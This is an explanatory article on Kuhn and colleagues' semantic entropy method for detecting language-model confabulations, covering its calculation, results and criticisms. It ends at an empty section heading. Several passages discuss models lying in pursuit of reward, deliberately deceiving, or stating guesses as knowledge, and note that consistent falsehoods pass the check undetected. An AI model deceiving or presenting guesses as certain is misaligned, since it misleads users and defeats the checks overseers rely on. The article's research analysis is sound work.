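# Limits and criticisms of Lorenz Kuhn's semantic entropy method for language models

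## What semantic entropy measures and what its authors claim for it

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. A model can answer a question differently each time, so a researcher collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups. A wide spread is a sign that the model's answer is probably wrong. The purpose is to catch some "hallucinations", fluent statements that are false or have no basis, when nobody at hand knows the right answer.

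Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, a paper at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Lorenz Kuhn was then a doctoral student at Oxford in Yarin Gal's research group, Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML). His OATML profile page, *Lorenz Kuhn*, lists safer and more reliable deep learning among his main interests. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, revised the calculation and tested it on a wider range of models and questions. Jannik Kossen, another doctoral student in the group, joined the original three for this paper.

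Researchers still use the method as a reference point. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a paper on how hallucinations build up in larger models, tests the original detector. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a variant that needs less compute to study when a small model should pass a question to a large one.

### Sampling, entropy and entailment

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each question therefore has a probability distribution over possible answers, and asking it repeatedly (sampling) gives an estimate of that distribution.

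Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.69 and ten have 2.30.

Earlier work applied this formula directly to the answers as strings of words, but language offers many ways to say the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues contrast text with image classification, where a picture in class 17 is not also in class 29. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are different strings, so a model that divides its probability between them has a high entropy over wordings, even though the choice of wording makes no difference to the reader.

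Kuhn and his co-authors treat two sentences as having the same meaning when each entails the other, a notion they borrow from linguistics. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The tower is in Paris" entails "The tower is in France", but not the other way round, so they differ in meaning. The test has to include the question because a short answer such as "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing by itself. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

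### The three steps

The calculation starts with sampling several answers to each question, ten in both papers' main question-answering results. In the 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues drew these at temperature 1, then took one further answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best reply. They scored that single answer as right or wrong, whereas they calculated the entropy for the question as put to a particular model.

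The method then groups the sampled answers into clusters by meaning. The first answer starts a cluster. An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If each follows from the other, the new answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model fine-tuned for judging entailment. For sentence-length answers, the *Nature* study instead prompted GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model. Clustering adds computation, and the entailment judgements can be wrong.

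The last step is the entropy itself. The probability of a cluster c, given the question x, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers s in it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all s in c

and semantic entropy is the entropy of the clusters:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), over all c

The 2023 paper works a small example. Asked for the capital of France, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Over the three wordings the entropy is

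−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94 nats.

The first two answers entail each other, so they form one cluster with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats.

(The paper prints 0.31 and 0.16, which are these values divided by the number of classes, three and two.) If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to merge and the value would have stayed at 0.94. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes only from what the answers mean.

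A model can give too many possible answers to add up, so the sum covers only the clusters that appear in the sample. The first paper averaged the negative log-probabilities of these clusters with equal weight. The second rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to one, then weights each cluster's negative log-probability by the cluster's probability. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the OATML blog post that accompanied the *Nature* paper, reports much better results from this change. The authors also average each answer's log-probability over its length, since length alone can otherwise make an answer look improbable. They concede that this correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

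The *Nature* paper adds discrete semantic entropy, which ignores token probabilities and uses each cluster's share of the sampled answers as the cluster's probability. Nine answers meaning Paris and one meaning London would again give 0.33. The authors needed this version for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, and they found it performed about as well as the full version.

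Two examples from the 2024 experiments with Llama 2 Chat 70B show the extremes of consistency in its answers. The model named Portugal every time it was asked which European country has fado as its national music. When asked for the function of the STARD10 protein, it said at different times that the protein regulates a cell-signalling pathway, the cell's skeleton, genetic recombination or fat metabolism. The reference answer is that STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein.

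### Confabulation

The protein answers are an example of what the *Nature* authors call confabulation, a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. They call an answer arbitrary if it is sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D, even though the instructions are identical.

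The authors chose the narrow term "confabulation" deliberately. "Hallucination" has come to cover almost every way a model can be wrong, which is why Farquhar considers the word useless, according to Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024). The authors see no reason to expect all those errors to have one mechanism or one remedy. Their remedy for confabulations fits the definition, because changing the seed will expose an answer that depends on it.

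Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, a follow-up from the same group, explain the underlying idea simply. A model that "knows" the capital of France will output Paris, Paris, Paris, while one that does not may output Naples, Rome, Berlin. One explanation they give is that language models have calibrated uncertainty, so the spread of a model's answers tracks how likely those answers are to be right. This is an empirical claim, which the experiments test.

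### The results

The usual score for such a test is the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed only slightly better than its best rival, entropy over wordings with a correction for length. With a 30-billion-parameter OPT model, semantic entropy scored 0.83 against 0.80 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 against 0.75 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. The number of distinct meanings among ten sampled answers showed a clearer difference. On TriviaQA, it averaged 3.89 when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. OATML later wrote that bugs in the code had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

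The main result comes from the 2024 *Nature* study, which used five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge drawn from Wikipedia, life sciences, real queries to Google Search, and elementary mathematical word problems. It tested six models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct 7B. The study used 400 test questions from each set, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the reference answers. The scores below are averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

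| Method | What it relies on | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer, after a few labelled examples | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | Spread of the answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | The model's internal activations, with labelled right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's advantage was steady across model families and sizes, with scores between 0.78 and 0.81. When a system declined to answer the questions with the highest entropy, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose more than it did with the rival methods.

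These figures are for models that are now several generations old and questions that the authors made harder on purpose. Some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the authors withheld them because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. They also noticed that P(True) improved with model size, and suggested that it might become more competitive for "very capable honest models" on familiar subjects. The 2024 data don't show how large the gap would be today.

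Press reports treated the AUROC of 0.790 as a success rate. Time wrote that the method could tell correct from incorrect answers about 79% of the time, and Axios that it could determine whether an answer is a confabulation about 79% of the time. Neither claim follows from the AUROC, which measures how well the detector ranks pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The share of answers it would classify correctly depends on where a user sets the threshold and how often the model errs.

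A second problem with the Axios version is that the test counted every wrong answer, not just confabulations. The authors therefore call their result a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. Some of the errors must have been consistent ones learned from the training data, which semantic entropy is not suited to detecting, and these lower the score. The overall AUROC is an average of the AUROC on confabulations and the AUROC on all other errors, weighted by how common each kind of error is. If, purely for illustration, one error in five was consistent and the detector did no better than chance on those, an overall AUROC of 0.79 would imply about 0.86 on confabulations.

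The argument is sound within its limits, but it doesn't help users much. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is right faces all kinds of error at once, so 0.79 is the relevant score for that purpose.

The authors also conclude that confabulations were a main category of error in the models of the time. They reason that the trained classifier could in principle learn to spot any kind of mistake, yet a method aimed only at arbitrary ones beat it. Farquhar told Time much the same, but granted that the share of hallucinations that are confabulations is difficult to quantify. This evidence is indirect, and the classifier's poor performance may be due as much to its simplicity (it was a logistic regression on the model's final internal state) as to the kind of errors the models made.

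### What the authors rule out

The 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy notes that language models are capable of deception in some cases, and calls this "something which our method does not protect against". In the ethics statement, Kuhn and his co-authors warn that systematic mistakes in assessing or communicating uncertainty could cause "unfounded and misplaced confidence" among people who read the scores. They advise anyone who deploys the method to evaluate it extensively in the setting where it will run.

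The *Nature* paper distinguishes confabulation from false answers caused by training on erroneous data (such as common misconceptions), by a model that "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or by systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. These other errors can look like confabulation to a reader who sees only one answer. They can also produce the same falsehood on every draw, which leaves a single cluster and an entropy of zero. The paper therefore states that the method "does not guarantee factuality". It also says that the analysis does not separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question or the data, so a high score alone does not show which of the two caused it.

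The blog post says more bluntly, "You shouldn't over-rely on it though." Its list of what semantic entropy "won't catch" is close to the one in *Nature*: a model trained into a wrong set of facts or a wrong style of reasoning, a model whose training does not carry over to a new setting, and a model engaged in "deliberate" deception. According to the post, a low score offers moderate confidence that the answer is free of a "careless error", which is much weaker than confidence that the answer is true.

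Farquhar acknowledged the method's limits most strongly in the University of Oxford press release *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*. He said the method will not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic". By this account from one of its inventors, the method does not help with the failures that matter most for safety. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University who was not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* that the paper covers "one little corner of this space".

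Kuhn and his co-authors argue that the errors semantic entropy can detect make up a large share of model mistakes, and that detecting them requires no labelled data. A trained classifier learns from examples marked right or wrong, and it relies on future questions resembling those examples. In their *Nature* paper, the classifier they trained on one set of questions performed worse when tested on another. Semantic entropy has no training set, so it does not depend on that resemblance. It also applies to mistakes that human overseers cannot recognise, and so could not have labelled, provided that the model does not make the same mistake every time.

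## Answers that are wrong every time: learned errors and deliberate falsehoods

The main objection to semantic entropy is that agreement among a model's answers shows that the model is stable but doesn't show that it is right. The method's inventors concede that it misses a falsehood the model repeats every time, so the dispute is over how often this happens and whether any other method does better.

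### Errors that survive fifteen more samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured such errors most directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's default answer, generated at temperature 0, and if it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent if any differed. In one of their examples, a model asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, which is magnesium, answers aluminium every time.

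Researchers counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing detectors find each type of error in four mid-sized models. They built a test set for each type, with the same number of wrong answers in each, and added right answers to both. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The table gives averages over the four models and two question sets. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

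| Detector | Mean AUROC, inconsistent errors | Mean AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The AUROC of 0.46 is low almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for having samples that all agreed. If every wrong answer in a test has zero entropy, none can score higher than a right answer. At best it can tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy and cannot exceed 0.5. The few scores just above 0.5 presumably arose because some answers did vary when the team calculated the entropy. Much the same applies to token probability, since an answer that appears in all sixteen samples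 must be a probable one.

Nothing in the selection forces the probe to fail, so its drop from 0.89 to 0.75 is a real finding. It suggests that, even inside the model, self-consistent errors look more like correct answers than inconsistent errors do. The effect of scale is also a real finding. If larger models lose their inconsistent errors but keep the self-consistent ones, a larger share of their errors will be ones that semantic entropy cannot detect. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy's AUROC over all errors would be about 0.80 if a fifth of them were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were.

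*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), which classifies errors by which detectors can find them, reports a fall of about this size. On TriviaQA, the best detector based on agreement between samples scored 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the fall. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time appears to make a self-consistent error, and wrong keys account for a larger share of a better model's apparent errors.

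### Where repeated errors come from

Some of these errors probably come from the training text. Tan and colleagues found blogs and articles that call aluminium the lightest structural metal. Other errors come from confusing closely related ideas, such as the new moon and the full moon. The team offers these only as case studies, because confirming the cause would require access to the full training data.

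*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2026), a paper at ICLR, describes another source, spurious correlations. These are features that often occur together in the training data although one does not determine the other. A surname is a statistical clue to nationality, for example, but a model that relies on it will be wrong every time about the many people whose surnames are misleading. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and on existing models, including GPT-5, these errors came with high confidence and did not become rarer with scale. Neither confidence filters nor probes caught them, and they persisted after fine-tuning meant to teach the model to refuse.

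A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) began with questions that a model answered correctly every time, both by default and in repeated samples. They then added a short preamble to each question. In one version, the user writes like a child who needs help with a big school project. In the other, a student named Bob, who only has to pass a test, answers questions from his cleverer friend Alice. The researchers collected the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

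That range alone doesn't show that these errors are a distinct type, because any imperfect measure misclassifies some errors even at its best threshold. The better evidence is that the same questions tended to produce confident errors under both preambles. For a Mistral model on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, about 16% of the questions with a confident error under at least one preamble had one under both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. The Alice-and-Bob preamble partly encourages mediocre answers, which makes the result slightly harder to interpret, but the pattern was similar with the child's preamble, which doesn't encourage them.

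A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models had the knowledge. It adjusted their internal activations in a way that can bring out a correct answer only if the model already has it. Errors fell by up to 22% on questions that the model had earlier answered correctly and by under 8% on questions that it had consistently failed, so even a model that has the correct answer does not always give it.

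### The charge that it is only clustering

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) draw the broadest conclusion from such errors in *Position*, an ICML conference paper. They argue that semantic entropy and most of its rivals are just unsupervised clustering, which means sorting data into groups without labels that define the groups. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, while other methods build a graph of similarities between answers and estimate how many groups it contains. Even P(True), on their account, divides the model's internal states into regions of high and low belief. Standard clustering scores measure how close together the points in each group are, but cannot measure whether the groups match anything real. They conclude that current methods are "fundamentally blind to factual reality".

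The description of semantic entropy is accurate, but the conclusion goes too far. A quantity calculated without reference to the truth can still correlate with it, and the *Nature* study measured that correlation against reference answers. The argument does establish that nothing guarantees the correlation, so it may weaken when the model or the questions change.

Chen and colleagues also compared which questions the different methods mark as most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B and a set of school science questions. The top tenth by semantic entropy and the top tenth by P(True) had a Jaccard similarity (the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.08. Two tenths picked at random would average about 0.05. This is only one model and one set of questions, but it is a reason not to treat either score as *the* uncertainty of a model. It is also hard to reconcile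 with the claim that the methods are all fundamentally the same.

Consistency between tasks is no safer a guide. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares ten models on whether they apply a concept the same way when they write something and when they grade it. The more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes in a clinical setting, though a correlation across ten models can't show why.

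Chen and colleagues want the field to use labelled data and external fact-checking instead. Labels help, but self-consistent errors remain harder to detect. Even when Tan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same set of questions, its average AUROC was 0.91 on inconsistent errors and 0.81 on self-consistent ones.

### Bringing in a second model

Defenders of semantic entropy can fairly reply that users can add another check for repeated errors, most obviously a second language model, since different models often have different misconceptions. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-7B consistently gave the same wrong answer and checked whether five other models consistently made the same error. The overlap ranged from 5.4% to 28.7%, and was highest with a larger model from the same family.

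Their cross-model probe uses this. A second model processes the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the second model's activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this estimate and the ordinary probe's. As the table above shows, this raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83. *Uncovering Confident Failures* (NeurIPS 2025) describes a method that needs no training and compares how similar the answers are within each of several models and between them. This method also found confident errors that were missed by checking one model's self-agreement.

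These results are encouraging, but the cross-model probe needs answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and one of semantic entropy's main attractions is that it works without them. The second model was also usually larger than the first, so some of the gain may come from its being more accurate, and the developer of a leading model has no larger one to use. A smaller verifier, with 3 billion parameters, improved the probe for Qwen2.5-7B, but only by about 0.01 on SciQ.

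Chauhan's results are less encouraging for strong models. When other models judged TriviaQA answers, the best judge scored 0.65 on GPT-4o's answers and 0.63 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's, no better than measuring agreement between samples. Chauhan also tested questions that have no answer, on which the models often confidently repeated a made-up one. Sampling, token probabilities and outside judges all performed close to chance on these questions, presumably because the judge had no more relevant information than the model it was judging.

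### How many errors still vary?

How much these failures matter depends on what share of a model's errors is arbitrary. "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" (*Nature*, 2024) infers that the share is large, but from questions that were deliberately made harder.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, although they were studying something else. They asked four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It kept the first answer if they were and declined to answer if they weren't. This is close to semantic entropy with a sample of two. The published scores imply the following error rates.

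| Model | Wrong answers, without and with the check | Right answers, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% |

For three of the models, a single repeat removed about two thirds of the errors. If the models judged consistency correctly, at least that share of their errors varied between answers, and further samples would probably have exposed more. For Claude Opus 4.5, the repeat removed only a third. A likely reason is that it already declined about a third of the questions without the check, while the others declined at most 7%. It may have been declining the questions on which its answers would have varied. If so, semantic entropy has fewer errors left to detect in models that have learned to decline such questions.

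These results seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, but the questions differ. SimpleQA asks for obscure details, such as the years in which Santa Anna was Mexico's vice president. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the share of such arbitrary facts a model gets wrong after its first stage of training will be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, it should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. No pattern in the data favours one wrong date over another, so the model's wrong answers are likely to vary. The paper's 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes a model that gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. With popular misconceptions, the training data repeats the same wrong answer many times, so the model tends to repeat it too.

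Chauhan's figures fit this explanation. The agreement-based detectors that scored only 0.65 on trivia for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.77 and 0.79 on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and things. The share of errors that are arbitrary probably varies by subject, and is high for obscure facts and lower for familiar topics.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers newer but less direct evidence. It tests models on 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. The drop could reflect intermittent failures, which semantic entropy needs in order to detect errors. But a model that fails one variant every time also lowers the 86%, and sampling that variant repeatedly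 would not reveal the error. The researchers also chose starting prompts that at least one model had failed in at least one of four tries, which favours unstable cases. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, whereas semantic entropy is best known for its results on factual questions.

The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may make its errors more consistent. Simhi and colleagues found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that about 20% of a base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of 0.5 or more. In the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. Llama and Gemma models showed the same tendency. These results concern token probability and instruction tuning in general, so they don't isolate the effect of training on human preferences. The method can still be useful after such training, since the *Nature*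 study obtained its 0.79 with models that had been through it.

### Lies and sincere mistakes

*HACK* distinguishes accuracy, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. It takes this distinction from earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model can be wrong without contradicting its own "beliefs". A model's belief is hard to define, but a workable stand-in is the answer the model reliably gives when asked plainly, with no incentive to say anything else.

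Suppose that four models are each asked ten times for the capital of Australia, and that each gives the same answer every time.

| The model believes | It answers | Accurate? | Honest? | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes | 0 |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No | 0 |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No | 0 |

Semantic entropy depends only on a model's answers, not on whether the model believes them. A model that gives the same answer every time gets the same low score whether that answer is a lie, a sincere mistake or the truth. A model that invented a new falsehood each time would get a high score, but so would an honest model that was guessing. Chauhan classes lies among the errors that a model repeats with confidence. That is a reasonable guess for a model whose training rewards one particular falsehood, but Chauhan argues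 for it without testing it on models that lie.

Simhi and colleagues use "dishonest" to mean only that an error conflicts with the model's knowledge. Their experiments don't show that the models intended to mislead anyone. The results lend some support to a suggestion in the *Nature* paper to extend the method to rephrased questions and hypothetical scenarios, as a form of cross-examination. In the *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* experiments, a model could answer confidently under one preamble and give a different answer to the plain question. Sampling answers under both wordings would have exposed the conflict. But such questioning would probably miss a sincere misconception, or a lie that the model kept up under every wording.

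Semantic entropy is more useful when a model states a guess as if it were knowledge, which is a milder failure of honesty. The model that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday had been told to reply only if it knew. Each date sounded confident on its own, but the disagreement among them showed that the model was unsure. A system that detected this disagreement could decline to answer or say that it was unsure.

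Common tests give developers little reason to build such a system. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of them award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". The table of SimpleQA results shows this effect. The consistency check cut errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, which is the number leaderboards usually report.

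Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes that threshold 50%, and a penalty of 3 makes it 75%. When the questions included the rules, the check improved every model's score at every penalty the team tried. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so declining every question would have scored higher.

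## The cost of sampling and the judgement of shared meaning

The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment needed only one extra answer per question, whereas semantic entropy normally uses ten samples. Critics object to the computation these samples require and question the reliability of the model that compares their meanings.

### The price of ten samples

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. The algorithm then clusters the answers by comparing each new one with a single member of each existing cluster. Each comparison takes two entailment judgements, one in each direction. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the algorithm must compare every pair, which takes the maximum of 45 comparisons. If all ten agree, it needs nine. Ten answers with two meanings need at most 17 comparisons, and ten with four meanings at most 30.

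The computation needed to compare two answers depends on the entailment model. Kuhn and colleagues consider it small because DeBERTa-large compares two answers faster than the main model generates one token. With GPT-3.5, which the *Nature* study used for sentence-length answers, each judgement requires a request to a large language model, and comparing ten answers takes between 18 and 90 requests.

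In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the method takes roughly ten times the compute of a plain answer in total, often comparable to having the model reason step by step. That estimate seems to assume about five samples, which the post calls "plenty". Gal argued in the Oxford press release that the extra compute is worth it where reliability matters. That is reasonable for a medical question, but less so for a service that answers millions of casual ones. The comparison with step-by-step reasoning is also dated, because many models now reason at length before they answer, and sampling such a model ten times means repeating that reasoning ten times.

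### What a small sample misses

Taking fewer samples reduces computation, but a small sample can miss the rarer answers entirely. If a model says Paris 90% of the time and London 10% of the time, its true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. Five samples will all say Paris with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The estimate is then 0, the same as for a model that always says Paris. Other samples overrepresent London and give too high an estimate, but not by enough to offset the underestimates. On average, discrete semantic entropy is 0.22 nats with five samples and 0.27 with ten.

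McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same shortfall in five real models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Nobody knows a model's true semantic entropy, so they substituted an estimate from 100 samples. Discrete semantic entropy from ten samples was too low on average, and the version that uses token probabilities was too low by almost the same amount.

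Underestimates can make the detector worse because they are uneven. Of two questions on which the model is equally unsure, one may get a zero and the other a high score by chance. If every score were too low by the same proportion, the AUROC would not change, because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

Raising the temperature would bring out rare answers sooner, but Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words, and the entailment model was right in only 61 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

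### Cheaper estimates

McCabe and colleagues correct the underestimate with a method from ecology, where researchers use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have not seen. If n answers contain k meanings, f of which appear exactly once, the estimated total is kn/(n − f) meanings. Ten answers that split 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 4 × 10/7, or about 5.7 meanings instead of the four observed. The team takes the larger of this figure and a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers entail one another, and adjusts the entropy for the meanings that are presumably missing.

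The correction needs no extra samples. It reduced the mean squared error by about a third to two thirds in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the uncorrected score. But when all ten answers agree, the sample gives it almost no information, so it would still miss the London answer in about a third of cases. It can also overcorrect. On three questions, a rare meaning turned up early in the sample and the corrected value was about ten times too high.

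Better estimates of entropy may not be the best way to improve detection. In the same experiments, the estimated number of meanings did at least as well as the corrected entropy. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes a newer estimator for small samples, and a variant of it came third among the methods the paper compared for detecting wrong answers.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) presents an algorithm that reduces the number of samples. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy and updates it after every answer. It stops sampling once that distribution is narrow enough, so it draws few samples for easy questions and more for hard ones. It also uses the token probabilities of an answer as a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. If the model gives the exact string "It's Paris" a probability of 0.95,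 the meaning "Paris" must have at least that probability, so even one sample shows that the entropy is low.

With this method, Ciosek and colleagues matched the AUROC of the original estimator using 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten. The method needs token probabilities, which some providers hide, and a prior estimate of how many meanings a question tends to produce. For each question set, the team got that prior by generating 100 answers to each of 200 prompts. A user with a new kind of question would have to repeat some of that work or hope the old prior still fits.

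The semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues avoid sampling at the time of use. They predict from the model's internal activations whether a question would have high or low semantic entropy, which takes a single pass through the model. Training a probe still requires computing semantic entropy by sampling answers to a set of example questions, but it doesn't require labels for right and wrong answers. The probe also needs access to the activations, which most commercial models don't provide. In the original tests, it was less accurate than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, it can also learn the method's clustering mistakes.

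### Deciding that two answers mean the same

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled generations for each question set. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in the paper's appendix). That accuracy is good for one comparison, but grouping ten answers takes at least nine. If each comparison had an independent 7.3% chance of error, ten answers with the same meaning would end up in more than one cluster about half the time. Real errors probably concentrate on a few awkward questions, so wrong splits should affect fewer questions than that. Still, wrongly splitting one answer from nine others adds 0.33 nats of entropy, as much as the London answer did.

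A later check by McCabe and colleagues was less favourable. An annotator sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions by meaning. Most of the questions had several right answers. Two entailment models agreed with the annotator on 80% to 89% of pairs of answers.

Kuhn and his colleagues published two failures of their method. In one, the question was what encephalitis inflames, and the system put "brain" and "central nervous system" in the same cluster, although only "brain" is correct. If a model gave each answer half the time, its semantic entropy would be 0.69 nats with the answers in separate clusters. Merging them would reduce it to zero and hide the error.

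The other failure is a false alarm. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat 70B answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice in the samples that Farquhar and colleagues print. The reference answer is 1998, so all three are acceptable. The method nevertheless put them in two clusters, which gives

−(⅓ ln ⅓ + ⅔ ln ⅔) ≈ 0.64 nats,

close to the maximum of 0.69 for two meanings. The entailment model made no mistake here. The full date entails the year and the year does not entail the full date, so the rule correctly keeps them apart. Whether the difference matters depends on why someone is asking, which the rule does not take into account.

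The *Nature* study used a looser rule when it compared short answers with claims from biographies. Two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would merge the two BSkyB answers. But the clustering compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster, which assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The looser rule breaks this assumption, because "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "1 June 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, all three answers join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it, "1 June 1998" starts a new cluster, and the entropy is 0.64.

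Transitivity can fail under the strict rule too, because an entailment model sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may then depend on the order of the answers, but they report no noticeable problem in practice.

The researchers chose the entailment model to suit the task. GPT-3.5 agreed well with human raters on full sentences. For the biographies, they returned to DeBERTa because it gave a higher AUROC on their training examples, and they loosened the matching rule because DeBERTa missed more true matches than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The choice is sensible, but choosing by AUROC requires answers already marked right or wrong, so the method relies on labels slightly more than it first appears to. The blog post strongly recommends checking real examples before using the method in a product.

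### Languages with little training data

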